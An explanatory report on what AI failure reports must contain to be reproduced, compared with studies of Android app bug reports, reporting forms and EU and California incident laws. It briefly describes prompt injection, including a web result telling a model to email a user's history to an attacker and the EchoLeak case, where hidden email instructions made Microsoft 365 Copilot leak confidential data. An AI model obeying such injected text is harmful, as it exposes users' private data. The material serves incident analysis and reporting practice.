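# Reproducing Reported AI Failures: What Public Incident Reports Leave Out, Compared with Mobile App Bug Reports

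## What someone needs in order to reproduce a reported failure

A bug report is a written account of a software failure, sent to the people who maintain the software so that they can fix it. The maintainers usually start by reproducing the failure on their own machines, because once they can trigger it at will, they can study it, fix it and test the fix. When someone publicly reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice or a coding agent deleted a database, developers, researchers and regulators also need to reproduce the failure to learn whether it would happen again and why.

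Whether someone can find out what they need to reproduce a failure depends on what the report contains. For mobile apps, researchers have reproduced reports by hand and counted what each one lacked. For AI failures, the evidence comes mostly from reporting forms, incident databases and attempts to rebuild incidents, so the figures for apps and AI do not measure the same thing.

### The three parts of a bug report

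Johnson, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Reproduction of Bug Reports for Android Apps*, studied 180 reproducible reports and looked for three kinds of information in each. The first is the environment, meaning the software, hardware and settings in which the failure occurred. For an app, this includes the app version, the operating system version and the device. The second is the steps to reproduce, which are the actions that lead from a known starting state to the failure. The third is the observed behaviour, which is what the system did wrong, as the reporter describes it. Someone who has followed the steps uses this description to judge whether the failure they see is the one reported.

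One example concerns GnuCash, a personal finance app. The reporter gave the app version (2.2.0), the Android version (6.0) and the phone (a second-generation Motorola Moto G), then listed five steps: go to the transactions screen, tap the add button, optionally enter a description, select the amount field, and long-press it. A keyboard appeared instead of the expected context menu.

That report is careful, but reproducing the failure took 13 actions on the screen. The instruction to go to the transactions screen covered three of them, and three other steps covered one each. The report left out the other seven. Most app reports have similar gaps, which Johnson and colleagues filled by trial and error, exploring each app until they found the shortest sequence that worked. They could do this because they could run the apps. They could not reproduce the failures in four reports from an earlier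 collection because those apps relied on servers that no longer ran.

### The same parts in a deployed AI model

Most AI products resemble those four apps in that the part that failed runs on someone else's servers. Models with downloadable weights are the exception. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds a product on it for users, such as a shop's support assistant. Sometimes one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

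The closest equivalent to an app version is the model version, the exact release or dated snapshot that produced an output, as distinct from the product name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind each model ID are fixed. But the shorter aliases that Anthropic accepts for some older models point to the most recent snapshot, and the routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change under the same ID, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" points to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on 24 June 2026, so a report that gives only this name also needs a date. Companies also retire old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 1 December 2026 as the removal date for the image model gpt-image-1.5 from its API, the interface through which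 other programs call a model.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before the user's input. Users seldom see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. A provider can also rewrite a prompt in minutes. The same paper documents how xAI changed the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function several times within one week of July 2025, removing and adding lines about politically incorrect claims. In January 2026 OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, and its *Model release notes* list the update under the same model name. Deployers can add their own instructions beneath the developer's, and *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) argues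 that in some supply chains no single party is well placed to know the whole text. Outsiders often work from leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), for example, relies on 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors.

Sampling settings have no obvious counterpart in an app. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from candidates with different probabilities, which is one reason the same input can give different results from run to run. Parameters such as temperature control the sampling, but deployers cannot always set them. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related parameters. Users can still choose an effort level, and a report on that model should record it.

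Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that to fix a problem they need to know the model and version, the access channel (website, API or another firm's product with the model embedded in it) and the user's location. If the model can take actions, the report also needs to include the enabled tools, any stored memory from past sessions, and the agent framework, the program that gives the model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds the state of each tool before, during and after the event, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

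For an AI failure, the steps to reproduce are the exact inputs, meaning everything the model received, word for word, including the full conversation, files, retrieved text and tool outputs. These can be very different from what the user typed. In an example that Neumann, Pi and Singh reprint, a user asks whether a basketball team won last night. The model searches the web, and one result contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model ignores it and gives the score. If it had obeyed, a report containing only the user's question would not have been enough to reproduce the failure.

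The table sets the two kinds of report side by side and gives the usual case for who can see what.

| App bug report | Deployed AI model | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App version | Model version | Product name, seldom the snapshot | The ID or alias it calls | Yes |
| Built-in configuration | System prompt | Usually no | Its own layer | Its own layer; the deployer's through logs |
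| Settings | Sampling settings | Rarely | Those the API exposes | Yes |
| Device and operating system | Access channel | Yes | Yes | Website or API, but not always the product around it |
| Permissions and connected services | Enabled tools and agent framework | In part | Yes | In part, unless it built them |
| Saved app data | Stored memory | Where the product displays it | If it runs the memory | If it runs the memory, or through logs |
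| Steps to reproduce | Exact inputs, with earlier turns and tool outputs | Own messages and visible replies | Full log, if it keeps one | What reached the model, while logs last |
| Observed behaviour | Output or action, and its effects | Yes | Output; effects only if someone reports them | Output; effects only if someone reports them |

Developers keep logs for a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A report that arrives after the retention period ends may concern inputs that no longer exist anywhere.

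### One failure, reported twice

Suppose that a shop selling coffee machines has a support assistant on its website. This invented post appears on social media, with a screenshot of the assistant's last reply:

> The shop's chatbot told me to put vinegar in a coffee machine that had bleach in it. The kitchen filled with gas. Don't trust AI with chemicals.

The observed behaviour is there, and so is a theory of the cause. Almost everything else is missing. A reader who opens the same chat window and asks how to descale a coffee machine gets advice to use vinegar, which is ordinary and harmless in a clean machine, and may decide that the customer made the story up. Another reader mentions the bleach in the same message, gets a warning about chlorine gas, and supposes that the shop has fixed the fault. With every item filled in, the report would look like this:

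| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access channel | Chat window on the shop's British website, 3 November 2026, 19:12 |
| Model version | Snapshot of 14 August 2026, which the shop calls by its full ID |
| System prompt | 212 words, attached in full; among them, orders to follow the product manuals and stay under 60 words |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, everything else at its default |
| Enabled tools | Search over the product manuals |
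| Agent framework | The shop's own chat software, release 3.1, which passes only the latest six messages to the model |
| Stored memory | None |
| Starting state | New chat, customer not logged in |
| Steps to reproduce | Four customer messages, attached word for word. The first mentions diluted bleach in the tank, against mould, and asks about the warranty. The next two ask about a replacement filter. The last asks how to descale the machine |
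| Exact inputs at the last turn | The system prompt; six messages, starting with the reply about the warranty, which does not mention bleach; a manual page that recommends white vinegar |
| Observed behaviour | Advice to add white vinegar to the tank and run a cycle. The customer did so and breathed in chlorine gas. A correct reply would have been to empty and rinse the tank first |
| Failure rate | Same advice in 19 of 20 repeated runs of the last turn |

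By the last turn the conversation had reached seven messages, so the chat software dropped the first, which mentioned bleach, and the model never received it. The customer could not have known about the six-message limit. The developer's log would show a routine question about descaling and a routine answer. Only the shop could connect what the customer experienced with what the developer logged, and only if it had kept the whole conversation and somebody had told it about the gas.

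### AI incidents, AI flaws and where people report them

Longpre and colleagues distinguish AI incidents from AI flaws. An incident is a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. In the coffee-machine case, the flaw was a limit that can keep a safety-critical message from reaching the model. The incident happened one evening in November, but the flaw had existed since the shop installed the software.

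Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must occur. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm and classes near misses separately as hazards. Ezell and colleagues adopt this definition. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts near harm. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and stops usually does not.

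That archive is a press-based database, which collects news coverage and other public documents. Its editors summarise each incident in about 500 characters. They record allegations without ruling on them, and may accept a case even if nobody knows the exact model. Developer forms instead let a user or researcher write directly to the company. Ezell and colleagues note that users who send OpenAI feedback can include a conversation ID, which the company's staff can use to find the logs. The ID can replace a good part of the table above for those staff, but it is useless to anyone else.

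Security disclosures come from researchers who report a weakness privately before it is made public, often through a bug-bounty platform or a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center. They can describe the attack in detail but include little about the system. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described the event but omitted the logs and design details that would explain why the assistant complied.

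Developers also publish their own accounts of failures. In May 2025, xAI attributed Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa to a change in its system prompt, which outsiders could not have confirmed from the outputs alone. Such accounts draw on the best evidence, but the company decides how much of it to release. Court filings can establish dates and name the parties, but until a court rules, they contain one side's allegations. Some laws also require reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. Those reports go to authorities and may never be made public.

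### Three questions behind the word "reproducible"

People who ask whether a report is reproducible may want to know whether the event happened, whether it can happen again, or whether the blamed cause was the real one, and each question requires different evidence.

Documents and logs establish whether an event happened. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reported incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error, which rerunning a model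 would not have revealed.

Someone has to run the system to learn whether a failure can happen again. A replay runs the incident's stored inputs again, which requires access to the logs. A replication rebuilds the incident in a test environment from the report, and whoever builds it must guess at whatever the report omits. Because outputs vary, both methods measure a failure rate, the share of repeated runs under the same conditions in which the failure occurs. Wang and colleagues calculate that 15 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and 30 such runs with about 11%, so a few clean runs do not show that failures are rare. A failed replication does not show that a report is false, because the failure may have depended on context the report left out.

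Testing the blamed cause takes a matched control, a copy of the test environment that lacks only that cause. For a given model, Wang and colleagues measure the effect of a suspected hazard as the difference between two probabilities of harm:

$$\text{effect} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability of the harm when the experimenter adds the hazard, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the probability when the experimenter removes it and changes nothing else. The report's claim holds for that model if the effect is above zero. In the coffee-machine case, the customer blamed the model's grasp of chemistry. Suppose the shop reruns the conversation and gets the dangerous advice in 19 of 20 runs with the six-message limit and none of 20 without it. The estimated effect of the limit is then 0.95, and the repair belongs in the shop's chat software.

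Whether a reported event happened is a separate question from whether the failure can be reproduced. A company may confirm an event that nobody can reproduce because the developer has withdrawn the model. A failure may also recur in a test for reasons unrelated to the original event, particularly when the report names no model version and testers have to use a current one, as Wang and colleagues mostly did.

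## Counts of missing information in mobile app bug reports

Counting what a bug report leaves out requires knowing what it should have contained, and the surest way to find out is to reproduce the failure. Johnson and colleagues did this for their 180 Android reports, half from users and half from developers. They classed anyone who had never contributed code to the app as a user, so their users probably include many programmers.

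### From 82,455 issues to 180 reports

All the reports came from GitHub, a website where developers keep source code and anyone with an account can file an "issue" about a project. The user half came from *AndroR2* (Wendland, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 90 reports whose failures the researchers had reproduced by hand. They started with 82,455 issues labeled "bug" in Android projects written in Java, posted between January 2016 and November 2020. Of these, 28,501 concerned apps on the Google Play store, and 6,365 of those contained the word "steps". Johnson and colleagues drew the developer half from the same 6,365 issues.

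| Stage | Reports from users | Reports from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "steps" | 3,842 | 2,523 |
| Closed by November 2020 | 3,005 | 2,045 |
| At most ten per project | 459, from 121 apps | 645, from 164 apps |
| The app's developers had reproduced the failure, and it took more than opening the app | 274, from 88 apps | Not a separate stage |
| The researchers reproduced the failure | 90 | 90 |

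For the user half, five researchers worked through the 274 reports on a Pixel 2 emulator, a program that imitates the phone on a computer. If a report didn't include an app version, they installed the last release before the report's date. If it didn't include an Android version, they used the target version set in the app's code. A second researcher repeated each successful reproduction, and the team then turned the steps into a script for UIAutomator, a framework that taps and types on an Android device automatically. The whole process took about six person-months.

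The researchers could not reproduce 184 of the 274 reports. In 76 cases they followed the steps and the failure did not appear, and in 56 they could not find or build a suitable copy of the app. The other 52 needed a second device (24), a personal account (16), files the researchers could not get (7) or a physical phone (5). For the developer half, two researchers drew reports at random from the 645 until they had reproduced 90, skipping any failure that appeared as soon as the app opened.

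Some failures could not be reproduced even with a script and a saved copy of the app. The four failures lost to server shutdowns all came from AndroR2, and Johnson and colleagues had to replace them with four other user reports. More detail in the original reports would not have prevented this, because reproducing the failures required servers that were no longer running.

### What the reporters left out

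Two researchers labelled every sentence, image, recording and log in the 180 reports as environment, steps or observed behaviour, then compared the steps with the scripts. Four reports did not include the observed behaviour, and 54 (30%) had no information about the environment. Only one report had no steps, but 92.2% lacked at least one step needed for reproduction, and 73.9% contained a step too general to correspond to a single action on the screen.

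These standards are demanding because the researchers counted every tap. The GnuCash report did not describe seven of the 13 required actions (54%), so even that careful report is among the 92.2%. It is also among the 73.9%, because its first instruction covered three actions.

Most of the missing actions belong before the first step the user lists, as another report, about the flashcard app AnkiDroid, shows. A user noticed that the eraser button stayed grey after they erased a drawing and drew again, and listed three steps. Wendland and colleagues needed 14 actions to reproduce the bug. The first eight came before anything the user described, with two to get through a fresh installation and six to create a flashcard to draw on. The user's three steps covered the remaining six actions, four in the first step and one in each of the others. Presumably the user already had flashcards and saw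 no need to explain how to make one.

Across all 180 reports, reporters left out 43.2% of the required actions, and most of the missing actions came before the first one the reporter mentioned. The totals for users and developers in this table are the sums of the two rows above them.

| Undescribed actions, as a share of all required actions | All reports | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first described action | 33.4% | 22.5% | 43.5% |
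| After the first described action | 9.8% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Total | 43.2% | 32.0% | 53.5% |

Johnson and colleagues present 33.4% and 9.8% as shares of the undescribed actions, but the two add up to 43.2%, so they must be shares of all required actions. Three-quarters of the reports left at least 20% of the required actions undescribed.

Developers left out more than users did, and the whole difference lies in the starting state, since both groups skipped about one action in ten once they had begun to describe what they did. A developer who works on an app every day has a copy already set up with accounts and test data, and may not think to mention that setup. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers picked the reports. Wendland and colleagues dropped user reports that the app's own developers had not reproduced, while Johnson and colleagues describe no such check for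 the developer reports. That check would tend to remove the least detailed user reports.

Reporters who described the environment gave enough detail to choose the app version, the Android version and the device. The count of 54 reports without a description may be slightly too high. The same paper separately counts 133 reports that give the environment in text, which would leave at most 47 without it, unless that count also included the discussion threads. The missing descriptions did limited harm because old releases of these apps survive and their dates are known. *On Using GUI Interaction Data to Improve Text Retrieval-based Bug Localization* (2023), which needed only enough information to find the right source code, examined the same collection and found only eight reports with no obvious version or commit (a saved state of the code).

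Discussion threads added useful information to 35 of the 180 reports, and in 22 of those a developer had asked for it. Twenty threads supplied environment details and 11 supplied steps. Even if all 20 belonged to reports that started with no environment information, 34 of those 54 reports would still have had none. Users' reports gained information more often than developers' (25 against 10). Most of the additions were to reports of crashes (15 of 50) and of wrong or missing output (17 of 60). Only two of the 55 reports about cosmetic faults gained anything, perhaps because a screenshot often shows the whole fault.

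### Which way the selection pushes the figures

The requirement for the word "steps" is the most important filter, since it removed 78% of the issues about apps on Google Play. Someone who writes that word usually lists some steps, so the filter largely explains why only one report in 180 had none. A report without steps leaves every action undescribed, so removing such reports also lowers the 43.2% figure. The filter probably lowers the 30% figure for the environment too, because a project that prompts reporters for steps is likely to prompt them for versions as well. Some discarded issues did contain steps, though, since a report such as "It crashes when I rotate the phone" describes a step without using the word.

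Keeping only reproducible reports shifts the percentages in the same direction. Of the 459 user reports that reached that stage, the app's own developers had failed to reproduce 170, or at least had not recorded doing so. The researchers then failed to reproduce two-thirds of the rest. The percentages exclude 76 reports whose steps did not reproduce the bug, some of which may have omitted a necessary detail. The size of this effect cannot be calculated from the published counts, because many of the other failed attempts had nothing to do with how the reports were written. For example, a complete report can still require hardware that the researchers did not own.

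Three choices by Johnson and colleagues raise their figures for missing information. They left out failures that appear as soon as the app opens, which need hardly any steps and so give a reporter little to omit. They counted actions from a fresh installation, although a maintainer who already has the app set up would not need all of the opening ones. They also weighted users and developers equally, although users had filed about 60% of the issues in the pool. Developers omitted more, so restoring that proportion would lower the share of undescribed actions from 43.2% to roughly 41%.

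None of these is nearly as large as the "steps" filter, so ordinary GitHub reports about Android apps very likely omit more information than these 180 did. Reports from the general public may omit even more, since few phone users have a GitHub account.

The 92.2% measures how often a reader has to work something out without the report's help. All but one of the reports contained some of the necessary steps, and the researchers reproduced every failure. *BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, 2026) restates the figure as 92% of reports that "lack all necessary" steps, which a reader could take to mean that those reports contained none.

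### Counts with fewer filters

In *Detecting Missing Information in Bug Descriptions* (2017), Chaparro, Lu and colleagues used random samples from the issue trackers of nine software projects, excluding only issues that were not bug reports. Two people read each of the 2,912 reports, and a third settled disagreements. Of these reports, 93.5% included the observed behaviour and 51.4% included steps to reproduce.

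In WordPress for Android, one of the nine projects, 153 of 274 reports (55.8%) described no steps, compared with 0.6% in Johnson and colleagues' collection. The two figures are comparable because both measure whether a report contains any steps at all, and most of the difference presumably comes from the "steps" filter. The WordPress figure has its own weaknesses. It covers a single app and is almost a decade old, and the readers counted only written text, although people reporting WordPress faults often posted screenshots instead. The readers also found it hard to tell a step from a passing remark. Across all nine projects, the first two readers agreed on whether a report contained steps in only 76% of cases.

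The share of reports that included steps to reproduce the bug varied widely by project, from 28.7% for the Apache web server to 76.4% for Firefox, whose reporting form had separate headings for steps, observed behaviour and expected behaviour. A single percentage for "bug reports" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what form reporters had to fill in. Chaparro and colleagues did not count environment details, so their study has no figure to compare with the 54 reports that lacked them.

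*Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports* (Saha, Moran and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for the share of undescribed actions. The team worked out the shortest sequence of actions leading to the bug in each of 48 Android reports and found that the reporters had left out 406 of the 599 actions, or 67.8%. As with the 43.2%, the unit is one action on the screen. This sample was also a selected one, drawn from 96 reports that earlier studies had used, so looser selection does not obviously explain the higher figure. The two teams may have credited vague instructions differently, and 48 reports is a small sample. Of the 48 reporters, 47 described the faulty behaviour, but only 12 correctly identified the screen where it occurred.

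The 43.2% and 67.8% figures both depend on somebody having first reproduced the failure, so a count of empty fields in published AI incident records can't be compared with them. That count could be compared with the number of bug reports that had no environment information (54), allowing for the different methods.

A recent count from a much larger set of app reports covers only images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Leveraging Images in Automated Bug Report Reproduction*, collected 50,988 reports labelled "bug" from the GitHub pages of open-source Android apps, without checking whether anyone could reproduce them. Images appeared in 15.7% of these, compared with 23.3% of the 180 reports that Johnson and colleagues studied. An image does not replace a list of steps, and most images in the larger set showed the fault itself. Still, the difference fits the view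 that reports selected for being reproducible contain more information than average.

Outside mobile apps, the counts vary with the kind of report. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) found steps in only 58 of 492 crash reports (11.8%). Many of the reports contained little beyond a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program failed. For the game Minecraft, *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) reports that someone could carry out the steps in 28.8% of steps sections. This test is stricter than the one Chaparro and colleagues applied, since a section can contain steps that do not work.

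Maintainers ask for more information far less often than reporters omit it. Sungur and colleagues looked at two projects that label reports needing more information. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, had applied the label to 2,742 of 71,527 closed reports (3.8%), and the Brave browser to 809 of 45,069 (1.8%). In the Android collection, developers had asked for and received useful information in 12% of the threads. The difference between 2–4% and 12% means little, because the label misses untagged requests and neither Home Assistant nor Brave is purely a mobile app, but both figures are far below the 92.2% of reports with missing information. Maintainers who know the software can supply most of the missing actions themselves, or can run the app until they find them.

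Sungur and colleagues also cite an older study by Joorabchi and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. It classed 17% of nearly 188,000 reports as non-reproducible and attributed 14% of those cases directly to insufficient information, or about 2.4% of all reports. Omissions are very common in bug reports, but by this measure they only occasionally prevent reproduction. They can also cause long delays. In one Home Assistant case, the reporter left the field for an example configuration empty, and four weeks passed before a maintainer asked for one. The reporter answered within a day, and the maintainers identified the cause two days later.

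### What developers need and what reporters find hard to supply

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues, 2008) surveyed developers and experienced bug reporters from the large open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and kept 130 consistent responses from developers and 215 from reporters. Its percentages are shares of respondents, so they cannot be compared with shares of reports, but they help explain why reports omit the information they do.

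Developers ticked the items they had used when fixing bugs, then chose the three that had helped most. Of those who had used steps to reproduce, 83% put them in the top three. The equivalent figures were 57% for stack traces and 51% for test cases, meaning small programs or inputs that trigger the fault. Environment details scored much lower, with 12% for the version, 4% for the operating system and 0% for the hardware. One Mozilla developer explained that most of the project's bugs appeared on every platform. Bettenburg and colleagues warn against reading too much into these low scores, since a developer may still need such a detail for a particular bug.

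That warning matters even more for phones, because some Android failures appear only with certain combinations of device and system version, as Johnson and colleagues point out. The 2008 survey predates most of the variety in Android devices, so it doesn't show that the environment was unimportant in the 54 reports that left it out.

The reporters had a good idea of what developers wanted. When asked which three items mattered most for fixing bugs, 78% included the steps to reproduce. Their ranking of all the items correlated strongly with the developers' own (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the ranking of what they supplied had almost no correlation with what developers found most helpful (−0.04). Of the reporters who had provided steps, 51% considered them among the hardest items to provide. The figure was 75% for test cases and 1% each for the version, the operating system and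 the hardware.

The two main gaps in app reports probably have different causes. People leave out actions because it is hard to notice and write down everything they did, including setup from weeks earlier. They more likely leave out the phone model or app version because nobody asked or they thought it unimportant than because it was hard to report. Even the developers in the survey, who had each handled at least 50 bugs, said that errors in the steps (79%) and incomplete information (74%) delayed them most. Bettenburg and colleagues recommended that bug trackers tell reporters what matters as they write and give them better tools for collecting it. Researchers have since tried this approach on mobile apps.

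## Audits of the forms and laws that collect AI failure reports

AI failure reports, like app bug reports, may omit the version because nobody asked for it. Anyone can check this by reading the forms, as Longpre and colleagues did for 12 systems that collect reports of AI flaws or incidents. The EU and California have also passed laws requiring some AI companies to report serious failures, and these laws, or their accompanying templates and codes, specify what a report must contain.

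### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues chose the systems that people in the field discuss most. Four collect reports for AI developers: Anthropic's form on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, Google's form for AI vulnerabilities, and two from OpenAI, one for ordinary users to report harmful content and one for security researchers on the platform Bugcrowd. Three belong to organisations that coordinate security work: the CERT Coordination Center, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and MITRE, a non-profit whose ATLAS project records attacks on AI systems. Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI. The last three are public collections of cases: the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database and the AIAAIC Repository.

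The twelfth is the OECD's common reporting framework, a standard set of fields that countries and institutions could share. The public cannot submit reports through it, but some governments, including the Dutch government, use it to exchange information internally.

The researchers recorded the design of each system, such as its scope and number of fields, and then checked it for 29 kinds of information. They counted information only if the form explicitly requested it, even if a reporter could have included it in a general description box. They examined ten of the systems between July and September 2025 and the other two in January 2026, so some forms may have changed since.

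| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |

The ranges arise because some fields appear only after certain answers. The 12 systems have between 7 fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS), but the number of fields is a poor guide to how much a form covers. The Bugcrowd form covers more kinds of information than the AI Incident Database, which has 19 fields. The OECD framework covers the most of any system in the survey, with little more than half as many fields as MITRE ATLAS. Most fields on the long forms are also optional, and someone can submit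 a MITRE ATLAS report with 38 of its 53 fields empty.

The 29 kinds of information are broad. They include instructions for reliably replicating the issue, supporting evidence, the intended behaviour, and any third-party components needed to reproduce the problem. They do not include the system prompt, the sampling settings or the exact inputs, so the survey would not have given a form separate credit for requesting them. Longpre and colleagues' examples of a system's identity, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are model names rather than dated snapshots. The survey is therefore good evidence about the general coverage of these forms but weak evidence about most of the details that a replication depends on.

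### A model name, but seldom a version

The survey found that most of the 12 reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open text field, as Google's form does. Developers say they also need the version and the access channel. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking. Other companies also embed it in products such as the coding tool Cursor, so a report that names only Claude could concern any combination of these.

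A careful reporter can type all of this into a text box, but the developer then has to read each report to find it and cannot easily sort or count reports by version. Reporters who don't know that the version matters are unlikely to mention it.

Many reporters could not fill in a version field even if it were compulsory. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and their views differed. Organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers warned that long forms with many required fields would discourage reporting, and they wanted an "unknown" option for questions that need specialised knowledge. Academic researchers doubted that a reporter could tell whether a system prompt or the training data had caused a failure, especially in a closed system. Longpre and colleagues also point out that users of online services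 often cannot see which version they are using, and that it may be impossible to reproduce a problem once the operator has fixed it.

Several developers proposed that forms identify the session in which the failure happened, for example through an automatically generated link, so that the reporter would not have to describe the system. The link would work well for the developer's own staff if the logs still existed, but like the conversation ID in OpenAI's feedback channel, it would be useless to anyone else.

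Recipients can also ask reporters for missing details, as app developers sometimes do. Only 3 of the 12 AI reporting systems accept anonymous reports, so recipients at the other nine should usually know whom to contact. But a reporter who never saw the version still won't know it when asked.

### What reporters write is a separate matter

An audit of forms shows what recipients request, but reporters may supply less or more. They can leave optional fields blank, or fill in a field without giving the information it was meant to collect. For example, in the sample report that Longpre and colleagues use to illustrate FLARE-AI, their proposed form, the version entry is "GPT-3.5-Turbo", which only repeats the model's name. Reporters can also paste a whole conversation into a description box, so a form with no field for inputs may still collect complete transcripts.

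Evidence from ordinary software suggests that the design of a form matters but does not ensure that people report how to reproduce a failure. Firefox's form had a separate heading for steps to reproduce, yet almost a quarter of the Firefox reports that Chaparro and colleagues read had no steps.

For the same reason, the survey's finding about model versions cannot be compared with the 30% of Android reports that lacked any description of the environment. The survey's finding is about 12 blank forms, while the 30% is a share of 180 completed reports. Calculating an equivalent figure for AI would require a sample of submitted reports, which outsiders can seldom get. Nine of the 12 systems have some way for a reported issue to become public, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

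### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could avoid the main weakness of public forms, because it falls on a company that can see much of what users cannot. Whether the company reports that information depends on how the rules are worded.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for reports on high-risk AI systems in the EU. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, specifies what reports on the most advanced general-purpose models should contain. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, and Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces its reporting section.

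| | EU, high-risk systems (draft template) | EU, general-purpose models (code of practice) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Software version of the system; no field for the version of a model inside it | Yes, as "the model involved", which the glossary reads as the relevant version | No |
| System prompt | No | Not by name, though it is arguably one of the inputs | No |
| Sampling settings | No | Not by name, though they could count as a contributing factor | No |
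| Exact inputs | No | "The inputs used", due by the final report | No |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Can the public read it? | The template makes no provision for this | No general access; confidentiality rules apply | No; an anonymised annual summary starts in 2027 |

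### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as recruitment, or is a safety component in a regulated product. Serious incidents include deaths, harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment.

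The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, however, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk obligations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 73 itself may not have been postponed. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the contents list published with the European Commission's *Recital 115* places information on serious incidents in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty to report has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections, so in practice the duty probably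 covers few or no systems before December 2027.

The draft template reads like a form for physical goods. It has fields for a serial number, a lot or batch number and a firmware version, and at one point it refers to the provider as the manufacturer. The "Model" field is next to the catalogue number and seems to mean the model of the product. A company could enter its own software's release number under "Software version" and never identify the language model inside. In the coffee-machine example, that entry would be release 3.1 of the shop's chat program, which is useful but doesn't identify the model snapshot.

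The template has one large box for describing what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, and final reports must also describe possible root causes. A provider could include the system prompt and the full conversation in that box, but the template doesn't require either. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aims to align this reporting with the OECD framework wherever possible, so later versions of the template may follow that framework more closely.

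Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Digital Omnibus made an exception for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. As Orrick explains, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, is solely responsible for these systems and receives their incident reports.

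### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models on the market, to report "relevant information" about serious incidents without undue delay. The chairs who drafted the code assumed that this would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The code lists the information to report. Companies that have not signed the code must still report serious incidents, but the list does not apply to them.

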